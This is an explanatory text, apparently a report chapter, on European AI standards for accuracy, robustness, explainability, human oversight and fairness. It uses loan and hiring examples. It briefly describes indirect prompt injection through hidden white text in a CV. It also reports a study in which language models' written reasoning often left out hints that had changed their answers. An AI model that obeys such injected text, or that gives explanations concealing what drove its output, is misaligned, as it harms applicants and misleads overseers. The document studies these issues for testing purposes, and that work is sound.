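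A rule based on the measured rate makes small tests attractive to providers of weak systems. A tool with a true rate of only 88% has about a 44% chance of scoring at least 90% on 50 cases, but only about a 0.3% chance on 2,000. If the rule uses the lower bound instead, good systems risk failing small tests. A tool with a true rate of 92% would pass a 400-case test only about a third of the time, and a measured rate of 92% would be enough only with roughly 710 or more cases. The lower-bound rule is better for the people affected because uncertainty counts against the provider, but large tests can be expensive where suitable data are scarce.

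The number of cases can also overstate how much evidence a test provides. If the chain makes four altered versions of each of 100 CVs, it has 400 files, but a tool that fails on one version will often fail on the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same CV, the 400 files would provide about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 88% to 96%.

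The standard also has to define what counts as a correct result. Fail-safe plans are a legitimate way to achieve robustness, so a tool might detect an unreadable scan and pass it to a recruiter. If 24 of the 368 correct cases were such referrals, the tool assessed only 344 CVs correctly by itself, or 86%. When a system relies on handing over control, the draft allows the provider to test how well it detects such inputs. The provider should report both the figure that includes referrals and the one that excludes them, because the deployer needs the second to estimate how much work to expect.

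Medical device manufacturers already use such rules. *Navigating the EU AI Act* describes one for validating inspections, in which the number of cases is ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability) and the inspection method must not miss any defect. High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which gives 299 cases after rounding up. These values suit a particular industry, but a general standard could require every provider to state its own confidence level and calculate the sample size from it.

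### The European drafts

JTC 21 had made considerable progress on its combined text before it opened separate projects on accuracy and robustness. According to ETUC, the working group discussed the remaining objections on 28 and 30 January 2026 and planned to send the final version to the Commission afterwards. In December 2025 AESIA told companies in its guide that the combined text would be the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness, so the guide is now out of date on this point.

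The new accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu. If the robustness standard is equally general, it can't simply list disturbances, because one list would not suit both chest X-rays and job applications.

Providers have more guidance on cybersecurity. In May 2026, CEN published the enquiry draft of prEN 18282, which JTC 21 had rewritten after the Commission's review. The German comment period ran until 15 July. The draft supports Article 15(5) and covers only threats specific to AI, leaving ordinary network and software security to other standards. It addresses poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it has clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and longer-term control.

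Its testing chapter includes a clause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. This matters because a system may resist an attacker who sees only its outputs but fail against one who has a copy of the model. Another clause covers acceptance criteria, and the scope states that the draft will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. Where techniques are immature, a provider may use an alternative if the usual technique is "not reasonably attainable", but must justify this in the technical documentation.

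The draft contains the Act's definition of risk, but one note follows the ISO/IEC 27000 family and links cybersecurity risk to harm "to an organization", so the disagreement over the meaning of risk comes up again here. A bank could read the note as a reason to protect its model from theft before protecting applicants from attacks that cause wrongful loan refusals. The drafters probably did not intend this, because the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they could easily make the note clearer.

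ETSI has published a separate baseline for AI security, EN 304 223. It covers a system from design to disposal, as Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* explains. It excludes systems that academics create only for research, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) entry. IoT Insider reports that the standard applies to systems with deep neural networks, including generative AI, a limit similar to that of the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The standard brings no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it, but it can help a company organise its security work while prEN 18282 remains a draft.

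### From the test to real use

The tuberculosis study illustrates why a good test result may not carry over to real use. Images that a developer sets aside from the original hospital are new to the model, but they come from the same place as the training images. The US images provide a harder test, but part of any drop in performance may come from different labels, because the Shenzhen images show confirmed tuberculosis while the US images show features associated with it. Two imaging studies are also a narrow basis for predicting how well test results for hiring or policing systems will carry over.

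Performance can change even when the model and the individual inputs stay much the same. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a German speech recognition system designed for equal numbers of men and women. If the system understands 96% of women's recordings and 88% of men's, its overall rate for that population is 92%. But if 80% of the actual users are men, the rate falls to 89.6%, below a 90% minimum. The deployer could predict this drop if the provider published separate figures for women and men.

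The draft therefore requires organisations to keep testing after deployment. They must regularly collect data representative of actual use and check the system's performance on it against the thresholds from the original validation. They must do this more often where the risk is higher. The draft also recommends checking whether moving to different hardware has affected robustness, since a change in numerical precision can alter a network's output. If a system continues to learn, the organisation must test each updated version on both the new data and the old, which would help it notice if the system has got worse at its earlier task.

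Testing a tool in use is harder when nobody knows the correct answers, as with the retail chain's rejected applicants. The chain could still change the layout of incoming CVs and check whether their scores stay the same, a method that the draft says needs no labelled data. This would detect unstable scoring, but not a tool that rejected the same good applicants every time.

### Generative models and agents

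A classifier has a limited set of possible answers, so a tester can easily count how many change when the input is disturbed. A generative model can give two differently worded answers that are both correct, or two nearly identical ones that differ in a single dangerous word. The tester therefore has to judge what the answers mean, which may require experts or another model whose own errors affect the result. Many generative models also give different answers to the same input, so a tester should run both the original and the altered input several times. Otherwise, ordinary variation could be mistaken for an effect of the disturbance.

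The disturbances also differ. *Lost in Vagueness* mentions MedFuzz, a method that tests medical question-answering models by adding misleading details about the patient. The European cybersecurity draft defines direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives instructions to the system, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides them in a document or web page that the system later reads. For example, an applicant could add white text on a white background to a CV, telling a hiring tool to recommend them. A test that only added typing errors to CVs would not reveal this weakness.

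According to its table of contents, CEN's 55-page draft devotes about one page to threats related to generative models, although other clauses also apply to these models. More detailed work is at an early stage. In February 2026, ETUC reported that ISO/IEC had approved a project on test methods and performance criteria for evaluating large language models. ETSI plans a technical report on generative AI, covering topics from deepfakes to confidentiality.

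A small drop in the success rate matters more for agents, because they carry out a series of actions. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent has a 99% chance of success at each one. If the steps are independent, it completes about 61% of its tasks (0.99⁵⁰). If a disturbance reduces the success rate to 98% per step, it completes only about 36%. A test of single steps would show a drop of one percentage point, although the share of completed tasks fell by about 24 points. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the actual loss may be smaller, but the provider would have to test whole tasks to find out.

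The ISO/IEC draft covers agents through reachability, meaning whether an agent can arrive at a particular set of states, such as a goal or a dangerous situation. It warns that tests may miss some sequences of actions and that the probability of those sequences is hard to estimate. It recommends testing such sequences statistically only when the range of possible outputs is small enough. An agent that writes emails and computer code far exceeds that limit, because it can produce a practically endless variety of text at every step.

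## Explicability and human oversight: what must be explained, to whom and for what

A robustness test can show that credit-scoring software gives stable results, but not why the software scored one applicant badly. Suppose Marta asks her bank for a €12,000 car loan. The bank uses scoring software from an outside company, so the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The software puts the risk that Marta won't repay at 12%, above the bank's limit of 7%, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The bank, the officer, an investigator and Marta may each need information about this refusal for different purposes.

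### Five terms for openness

The table defines five terms that people often use interchangeably. The definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability follow ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability. The definition of traceability follows JTC 21's draft on logging.

| Term | Meaning | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The ethical principle that a system's workings, purpose and decisions should be open and explainable to those affected | Marta understands the refusal well enough to contest it |
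| Transparency | Appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned | The bank knows that the software is less accurate for applicants under 25 |
| Explainability | A particular audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour | The officer can see which facts raised Marta's risk |
| Interpretability | The model's own structure is intelligible | The officer can work out the 12% from a page of rules |
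| Traceability | Somebody can trace the system and its history | An investigator can establish which version scored Marta |

It makes little sense to call a system explainable without specifying to whom. A chart of a model's internal signals may explain the refusal to a developer and mean nothing to Marta. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and open access isn't enough to provide it. ISO/IEC note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone who can inspect every one.

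Transparency is a weaker requirement than explicability. The bank could receive a full account of the training data, the accuracy and the known weaknesses and still not know why Marta scored badly. Under ISO and IEC's older AI vocabulary, making such information available was enough. TS 6254 changed the wording so that someone has to communicate it, which makes a warning placed deep in a long manual harder to defend.

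ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) uses the terms differently. It treats "explicability" and "explainability" as synonyms and uses "explicability" because "explainability" is less accepted in British English. It defines transparency as openness to inspection "with no hidden properties", but leaves intellectual property protections intact. A provider could therefore argue that its scoring formula is a trade secret, and the specification doesn't settle how much the provider may hide.

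### Four people and one refusal

Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank instructions for use that cover the software's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The bank needs most of this information before it meets Marta. If the provider warns that the software performs poorly for people who have recently changed jobs, the bank should be wary of a score for someone who started her job 14 months ago. The instructions must also describe any functions that help to explain individual outputs, but only "where applicable", so a provider might claim that its software has none.

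The bank, as the deployer, also has duties. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, deployers must follow the instructions, put the oversight measures into practice, check that input data are relevant and representative, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the loan officer to understand the software's capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The officer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. The article also mentions a stop button or similar procedure, which matters more for machinery than for lending. In Marta's case, the officer mainly needs to know which facts raised her score and to have enough time and authority to disagree with it. One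 officer is enough because the Act generally requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

An investigator who looks into the refusal months later relies on the logs required by Article 12. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under that article as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For Marta's loan, useful entries would include the time, the software version, her data, the score and what the officer did. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a log could record that a routine check of her income never ran.

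None of these entries explains the score. But if the provider has kept the old version of the model, the investigator can enter Marta's logged data again, change one fact at a time and see whether the score changes. These results are stronger evidence than an explanation saved on the day of the refusal, because the investigator can test them.

Article 86 gives Marta herself the right to ask the bank for clear and meaningful explanations of the software's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank makes the decision, so if the officer refused her for a reason unrelated to the score, the explanation should include that reason. She needs to be able to spot a mistake, such as a missed payment that was really her former husband's, and to find out what would have led to a different decision, neither of which she could do from a list of the software's average error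 rates.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and for credit the GDPR often does. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been unable to get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be. In 2023 the Court had held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. These rules therefore still cover Marta's case even if an officer simply signs off every score.

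### What the standards supply

| Document | Stage in 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Published in 2025 | A classification of the information that people may need about an AI system |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in 2025 | Methods for explaining models, and guidance on choosing among them |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging capabilities and a common model for recording events |
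| ISO/IEC 42105 | Under development | Guidance on human control and monitoring |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | Published in 2025 | Documentation of a system's purpose and data, and evidence about its results |
| prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft | Requirements for choosing, recording and protecting logged events |
| prEN 18229-2 | Draft | Requirements and guidance on transparency |
| prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry draft | Requirements for choosing and testing oversight measures |

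CEN and CENELEC have adopted the transparency classification from ISO/IEC (2025) as a European standard, but its headings alone don't determine whether a provider's description is good enough for a bank. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-2* is meant to add requirements that apply to every sector. The JRC wanted such requirements to ensure that the information is comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable to its intended audience. These are demanding criteria for one document that has to serve banks, hospitals and police forces.

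ETSI's specification separates static explicability from run-time explicability. Static explicability is detailed documentation of the system's purpose, its data sources and who is liable for it, while run-time explicability concerns evidence about how the system reached its results. ETSI expects providers to describe the purpose in natural language for a lay person. Asking a simple question such as "why was this data source selected?" can then expose a biased design, such as a recruitment tool that filters candidates by a personal characteristic. An annex covers the risk that explanations can help an attacker copy the model.

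CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* provides the common information model for logging. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, makes parts of it binding, along with parts of the standards on quality management and risk management, so a provider who wants to follow prEN 18229-1 will need all four documents.

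The international ISO/IEC draft on oversight applies to all types of organisation, but the requirements will come from prEN 18229-3, whose table of contents DIN (2026) published in August. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For example, a loan officer might review a sample of last week's refusals, be alerted only to borderline cases, or watch results as they come in. The draft also has clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do when overseers are overloaded, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible.

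### Clear explanations can be false

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the system's output. No published scope or clause heading among these eight documents makes faithfulness a general requirement. According to ISO/IEC, TS 6254 allows an explanation for an end user to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

Under the specification's definitions, an explanation can be based on either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification identifies information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. The bank could therefore tell Marta that her debts are high, a sensible ground for refusing a loan, even if the software had reacted to something else.

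An officer can't "correctly interpret" an output, as Article 14 puts it, by reading a false account of how it was produced. The Court's phrase "actually applied" also suggests that an explanation should describe the real procedure. A European standard that let providers offer any plausible justification would therefore fit poorly with both Article 14 and the Court's wording.

Even faithful methods can give different answers. Suppose the software starts every applicant at a risk of 2% and adds four points for a recent missed payment. It adds another six points if the applicant has high debts and less than two years in the same job, but nothing for only one of these. All three facts apply to Marta, so her risk is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12%. Here are three ways to calculate how many points each fact contributed:

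| Method | Missed payment | High debts | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one fact from Marta's file | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Add one fact to a file that has none of them | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order of adding the facts | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The third row gives the facts' Shapley values, which underlie SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods. By this measure, the missed payment is the biggest reason. But without Marta's missed payment, her risk would still be 8% and the bank would still refuse her. If she paid off her debts, her risk would fall to 6% and she would get the loan. The first row is more useful to her, although all three calculations are correct. A standard therefore has to specify which question an explanation must answer before it can sensibly prescribe a method.

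Explanation methods disagree on real data as well as on invented examples. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues applied six common methods to models trained on four real datasets, including one on German credit applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Many of the data scientists they asked dealt with such conflicts using ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method. A provider could exploit the disagreement by trying several methods and reporting the one whose explanations look best.

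Testers can check faithfulness without settling which method is best:

- Change a fact that the explanation names and see whether the score moves as claimed.
- If the explanation promises approval under other conditions, enter those conditions and see whether the software approves the loan.
- Change facts that the explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's postcode, and see whether any of them matters more.
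- Give people the explanations, ask them to predict the software's decisions on new files, and count how often they are right.

The last check measures what ISO/IEC call behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes people predict from an explanation match the system's real decisions. The result needs to be compared with a baseline. If the bank refuses 70% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 70% of the time, so explanations that raise this to 75% add little. Accurate predictions also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. If income and postcode are correlated, an explanation based on income might predict 95% of decisions made by software that really uses postcodes, an error the third check would expose.

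An explanation can be simplified and still pass these checks. The bank could tell Marta only that she would have got the loan with lower debts. That explanation omits two of the three facts, but it is true and she can act on it. A standard could permit omissions of this kind and still prohibit citing a fact that made no difference to the decision.

### Explanations written by language models

If the bank used a language model to assess loan files, the model could write its own explanation, which would probably read better than a table of points. In 2025, Anthropic tested how far such explanations reflect what drove a model's answer. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned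 it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the method works for any model. A tester could add "a colleague recommends refusal" to half of a set of loan files, find the files where the note changes the decision, and count how many of the written explanations for those files mention the note. If the model fails this test, that would be a good reason not to give its own account to Marta or the officer, however convincing it sounds.

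The test covers only influences that the tester thought to insert, so even a model with a high score could still have reacted to Marta's surname and left that out of its reasoning.

### Do overseers correct bad advice?

For the Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight of AI. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants and experts on fair AI.

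The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases and were equally likely to follow the generic system and the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

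The overseers followed the advice 55% of the time, which doesn't look like blind obedience, but they were no more likely to reject it when it was discriminatory. Warning them about automation bias, as Article 14 suggests, might make them reject more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to reject. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants were prone to accept suggestions that matched their own discriminatory preferences, so an overseer can add bias as well as remove it.

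The experiment doesn't show that every kind of oversight fails. An officer judging single applications will struggle to recognise discrimination, which often becomes visible only across many of them. The bank could get much better evidence by having someone compare refusal rates between groups every month.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), rejects, among others, the assumptions that automation does not influence human judgement and that systems will hand control to people in atypical situations. The second assumption matters for the alert-based measures in prEN 18229-3, because if the software reaches a wrong result about Marta with high confidence, it raises no alert and the officer never sees her file.

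Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to audit human oversight. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and can stop the system. A checklist costs little, but an overseer who meets every item may still miss every error. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately.

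An empirical test for the bank might use 200 files. In 20 of them, the testers would plant an error that makes the software's recommendation wrong. The table shows how three officers might perform.

| Officer | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overturned | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 180 (90%) |
| Intervenes selectively | 15 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 186 (93%) |
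| Intervenes too often | 15 of 20 | 27 of 180 | 168 (84%) |

The first officer gets 90% of decisions right but provides no oversight. The third catches as many errors as the second but leaves applicants and the bank worse off than if nobody had intervened. A useful standard would therefore require reporting the rate of errors caught, the rate of correct results overturned and the final accuracy.

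Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. People may disagree about what counts as an error, particularly where definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be safer to make the test compulsory wherever an overseer is the main protection against a serious risk.

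The European draft seems to be moving in this direction. The table of contents from DIN lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, but doesn't show how demanding the test is. If the test measures only how often people follow the system, the professionals in the JRC experiment might pass. The enquiry, which DIN says stayed open in Germany until 7 October 2026, was a chance to correct this.

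### Fewer errors or a readable model?

If explanations can mislead and overseers miss errors, one remedy is to require models that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019. Applied to loans, the argument runs:

1. A wrongful refusal can do serious harm, so people must be able to find and contest errors.
2. An explanation added to an opaque model is normally an approximation, so it will sometimes be wrong about the model.
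3. Marta and the officer can't tell when it is wrong.
4. A readable model needs no approximation, because its rules are the explanation.
5. On data such as income and payment history, readable models can usually be about as accurate as opaque ones.
6. Banks should therefore use readable models.

The case for the opaque model starts from the same concern about harm:

1. Wrongful refusals hurt applicants, and loans that people can't repay hurt borrowers and the bank.
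2. In some uses the best opaque model makes fewer of these errors than the best readable one.
3. Tests can establish this without anybody reading the model, just as doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism they don't fully understand.
4. Most people never contest a decision, so fewer errors help them more than better reasons.
5. Where the opaque model is more accurate, banks should therefore use it.

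Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a year. The opaque model makes 300 wrongful refusals and 300 bad loans, and the readable model makes 400 of each. The number of errors that remain depends on how many of them people correct. If appeals and oversight reverse 10% of the opaque model's wrongful refusals, 270 remain. People would have to reverse more than 32.5% of the readable model's wrongful refusals to leave fewer than that.

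That threshold covers only refusals. Borrowers rarely appeal against a loan they can't afford, so most bad loans go uncorrected. The opaque model leaves 570 errors of both kinds combined. For the readable model to leave fewer, people would have to reverse more than 57.5% of its wrongful refusals. The JRC experiment gives little reason to expect ordinary oversight to achieve this, although it did not test readable models.

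Readability helps more before the software goes on sale. Someone reading the rules might notice that the model penalises a gap in employment, and the developer could then remove that rule for every applicant, which is more than any appeal by Marta could achieve. This works only if the model is short enough to follow, because hardly anyone would find the bad branch in a decision tree with 5,000 branches, even though such a tree is readable in principle.

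The argument depends on whether readable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones, and for credit there is some evidence that they can. In a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team built a readable model for predicting defaults on credit secured by people's homes, and it was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried. Where that happens, an opaque model leaves Marta worse off without benefiting the bank. Matching accuracy is much less plausible for chest X-rays or spoken language, where no short list of rules describes the input well.

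The Act does not prohibit opaque models in high-risk uses, and a general ban would go too far, since it could force a hospital to accept more missed diagnoses. A standard could instead require the provider to build a serious readable alternative, test both models on the same cases and report each model's wrongful refusals and bad loans separately. A provider that still chose the opaque model would have to show how many errors that model avoids and that its explanations pass the faithfulness checks. The provider of the loan software might well find no good reason to keep the opaque model.

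## Ethics and fairness: what a standard can require

With a readable model, the loan officer could see that the software penalises a gap in employment. Whether a bank should penalise such gaps is an ethical question, which a standard can address by fixing an outcome, prescribing a procedure, setting competence requirements for the people who decide, or requiring disclosure. For each approach, the table gives a possible clause for the retail chain's hiring tool and a way the chain could comply and still treat applicants unfairly.

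| The standard sets | Possible clause | How the chain could comply and still be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | The tool shall accept qualified women and qualified men at rates no more than five percentage points apart | The tool treats older applicants badly, and nobody measured that |
| A procedure | The provider shall compare acceptance rates between groups and decide how to deal with any gap | The chain finds a large gap, records it and decides to live with it |
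| Competence | Whoever approves the comparison shall have training in ethics and non-discrimination law | A trained person objects and management overrules them |
| Disclosure | The provider shall give deployers the acceptance rates for each group | Employers read the figures and buy the tool anyway |

Only the outcome clause can force the chain to change its tool, but a committee would have to defend five percentage points as the right limit for every employer in Europe. The other three clauses leave the decision to the chain, although they can make a bad decision easier to spot. Committees can agree on them much more easily, which may be why JTC 21's documents on ethics deal with competence and procedure.

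### Ethicists, tools and training

JTC 21 has finished one standard on ethics, EN 18274:2026, which covers the competences of professional AI ethicists. The enquiry draft, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), describes eleven competences, including ethical reasoning, ethics-based auditing, mediation and distinguishing ethical concerns from legal ones. Ethicists demonstrate their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by being able to carry out the tasks. The draft is intended as a basis for certification.

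Suppose the chain's ethicist finds that the hiring tool rejects too many returning parents. Under the draft, ethicists are primarily "advisors rather than judges of what is ethically correct", and the organisation's leadership makes the final decision. The chain also decides which tasks the ethicist gets. The ethicist's contract must ensure the independence needed for the job, but the draft only recommends safeguards for whistle-blowers.

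The company is legally responsible for the tool, and an ethicist with a veto could block it without sharing that responsibility. That is a good reason to leave the decision to the company, but it means the standard can improve the advice a company receives without changing what the company does. The draft also sets no levels of proficiency. One certification body could accept a short course while another requires a master's degree, so an employer may learn little from the certificate alone.

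The Commission did not request this standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, so a provider that hires a certified ethicist gains no presumption of conformity. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard.

Three more documents were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Two are technical specifications, which standards bodies use for subjects not yet ready for a full standard. One will give guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues during an AI system's life, so it belongs with the procedures. The other will give guidance on training organisations in AI ethics and social concerns, which extends the idea of competence from one specialist to a whole workforce. Both are titled as guidance, so a company will probably be free to ignore much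 of their content.

The third is a technical report on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score loan applicants, to carry out this assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The report can explain how to do this but can't require anything. Denmark's national human rights institute and a European centre for non-profit law already published another guide for deployers in December 2025. According to ETUC, the process includes judging how severe and likely the harm is, involving the people affected and monitoring the measures taken.

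### The agreement with the Fundamental Rights Agency

In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC signed a memorandum of understanding with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to FRA, the memorandum is the basis for cooperation within JTC 21, and the agency will contribute its research findings and expertise in fundamental rights. FRA, CEN and CENELEC also hold three of the five permanent seats on the Advisory Forum, which the Act set up to advise the Commission and the European AI Board, where national governments are represented.

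The agreement runs for an initial three years, with a review every year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026). The agency's role is to give advice, and neither announcement mentions a vote or a veto, so the national members can still adopt a text that the agency opposes.

FRA's knowledge could still be useful to the drafters. For a recent report on high-risk AI, it interviewed providers and deployers in employment, education, migration, policing and public benefits. A committee of engineers may know how to measure a gap in acceptance rates but not how recruiters respond to one. Davis and Schmidt (2025) report in *Standardised bias?* that the Commission had already told CEN and CENELEC, in its draft request of January 2025, to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

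The working group on risk management had finished its draft a month before the signing, so the agency could influence that text only through later comments. The drafts on bias and datasets were still open.

### What Article 10 demands of data

Article 10 covers the data used to train a system, to tune it (validation data) and to test it. If a system doesn't learn from data, only the test data have to comply.

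The provider must have suitable practices for design choices, the origin of the data, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measure. These assumptions are easy to overlook. If the chain trains its tool on managers' ratings of past employees, it assumes that the ratings measure performance. But they may partly measure who stayed late, and the tool would then learn to prefer people without childcare duties.

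When the provider examines the data for bias, it must pay particular attention to feedback loops. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, so job applications from Dutch shops may be poor data for a hiring system used in Portugal.

Another of the article's phrases, "sufficiently representative", is hard to apply. Suppose 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority. A test set of 2,000 applications with the same proportions contains 100 from the minority, of whom perhaps 40 are qualified. If the tool accepts 32 of those 40, its measured acceptance rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 92%, so the test would detect only a very large bias. To test the tool properly, the chain needs more minority applicants than a proportional sample contains, so a standard should not treat "representative" as simply meaning proportional.

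Two drafts are meant to supply the detail. According to CEN, prEN 18284 defines metrics and methods for assessing whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct. prEN 18283 deals with bias in data and in design choices such as the algorithm. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for both, describes their state in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The dataset draft followed data from collection through labelling and release to retirement, and referred to the bias draft for methods of removing bias. The bias draft covered how to assess bias, reduce it and reduce its effects, though Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the heading "Measures of bias".

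The working group reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. CEN issued the draft prEN 18283 later that year, and the German edition is dated November 2026.

#### Unwanted by whom?

The published scope of prEN 18283 covers bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer, judged against what they specified for the system. ETUC's February 2026 summary describes this as bias they do not intend. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook for national equality bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) explains that a general standard can't list unwanted biases because they depend on what each system's provider or deployer wants.

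If an employer asks for a tool that favours applicants under 35, the employer wants the bias, so on a literal reading it could fall outside the scope. Article 10 makes no exception for bias that someone wants, and EU law can prohibit discrimination whether or not anyone intended it. The scope does add "in the context of the AI Act", so it could reasonably be read as treating any bias the law forbids as unwanted. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

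#### Data that providers may not want to hold

The chain has to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether its tool disadvantages them. Data protection law generally prohibits processing such sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers to process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias.

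JTC 21 was not standardising this paragraph in 2025. According to Davenport, this was because the paragraph is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee had no earlier practice to draw on and lacked the specific knowledge. In particular, it didn't know how to standardise "strictly necessary".

The 2026 amendment widened the permission but kept the condition of strict necessity, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for that condition in January. The permission seems to have moved from Article 10(5) to Article 4a, because another article of the Act now refers to 4a instead of 10(5) in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). None of this helps the chain decide when sensitive data are strictly necessary.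 A cautious legal department may prefer not to collect them, which would leave the chain with no direct way to measure ethnic bias.

### Equal errors, unequal selection

Suppose the chain does have the data. Its tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 600 are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 400 are qualified. It accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group. It therefore accepts 520 people from A (480 + 40) and 380 from B (320 + 60).

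Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, describes several fairness measures that apply here. Three of them give different verdicts on the tool:

- Equalised odds requires the same acceptance rate for qualified people in each group, and the same rate for unqualified people. The tool passes.
- Statistical parity requires the same selection rate in each group. The tool fails, because it selects 52% of A and 38% of B, a ratio of 0.73.
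- Predictive parity requires the same precision, meaning that a selected applicant is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from. The tool fails again, with 92% for A (480 of 520) and 84% for B (320 of 380).

No bug causes the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the tool accepts and *f* the share of unqualified people it accepts. Then

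selection rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

precision = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*, so the tool ignores qualifications. Precision then equals *p*, which differs between the groups. So no tool that selects anyone can satisfy all three measures when the groups differ in *p*. Even a perfect tool would fail statistical parity, because it would accept 600 people from A and 400 from B. That ratio of 0.67 is further from equality than the flawed tool's 0.73.

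A dispute in the United States made this conflict famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS used a different measure of fairness and replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups.

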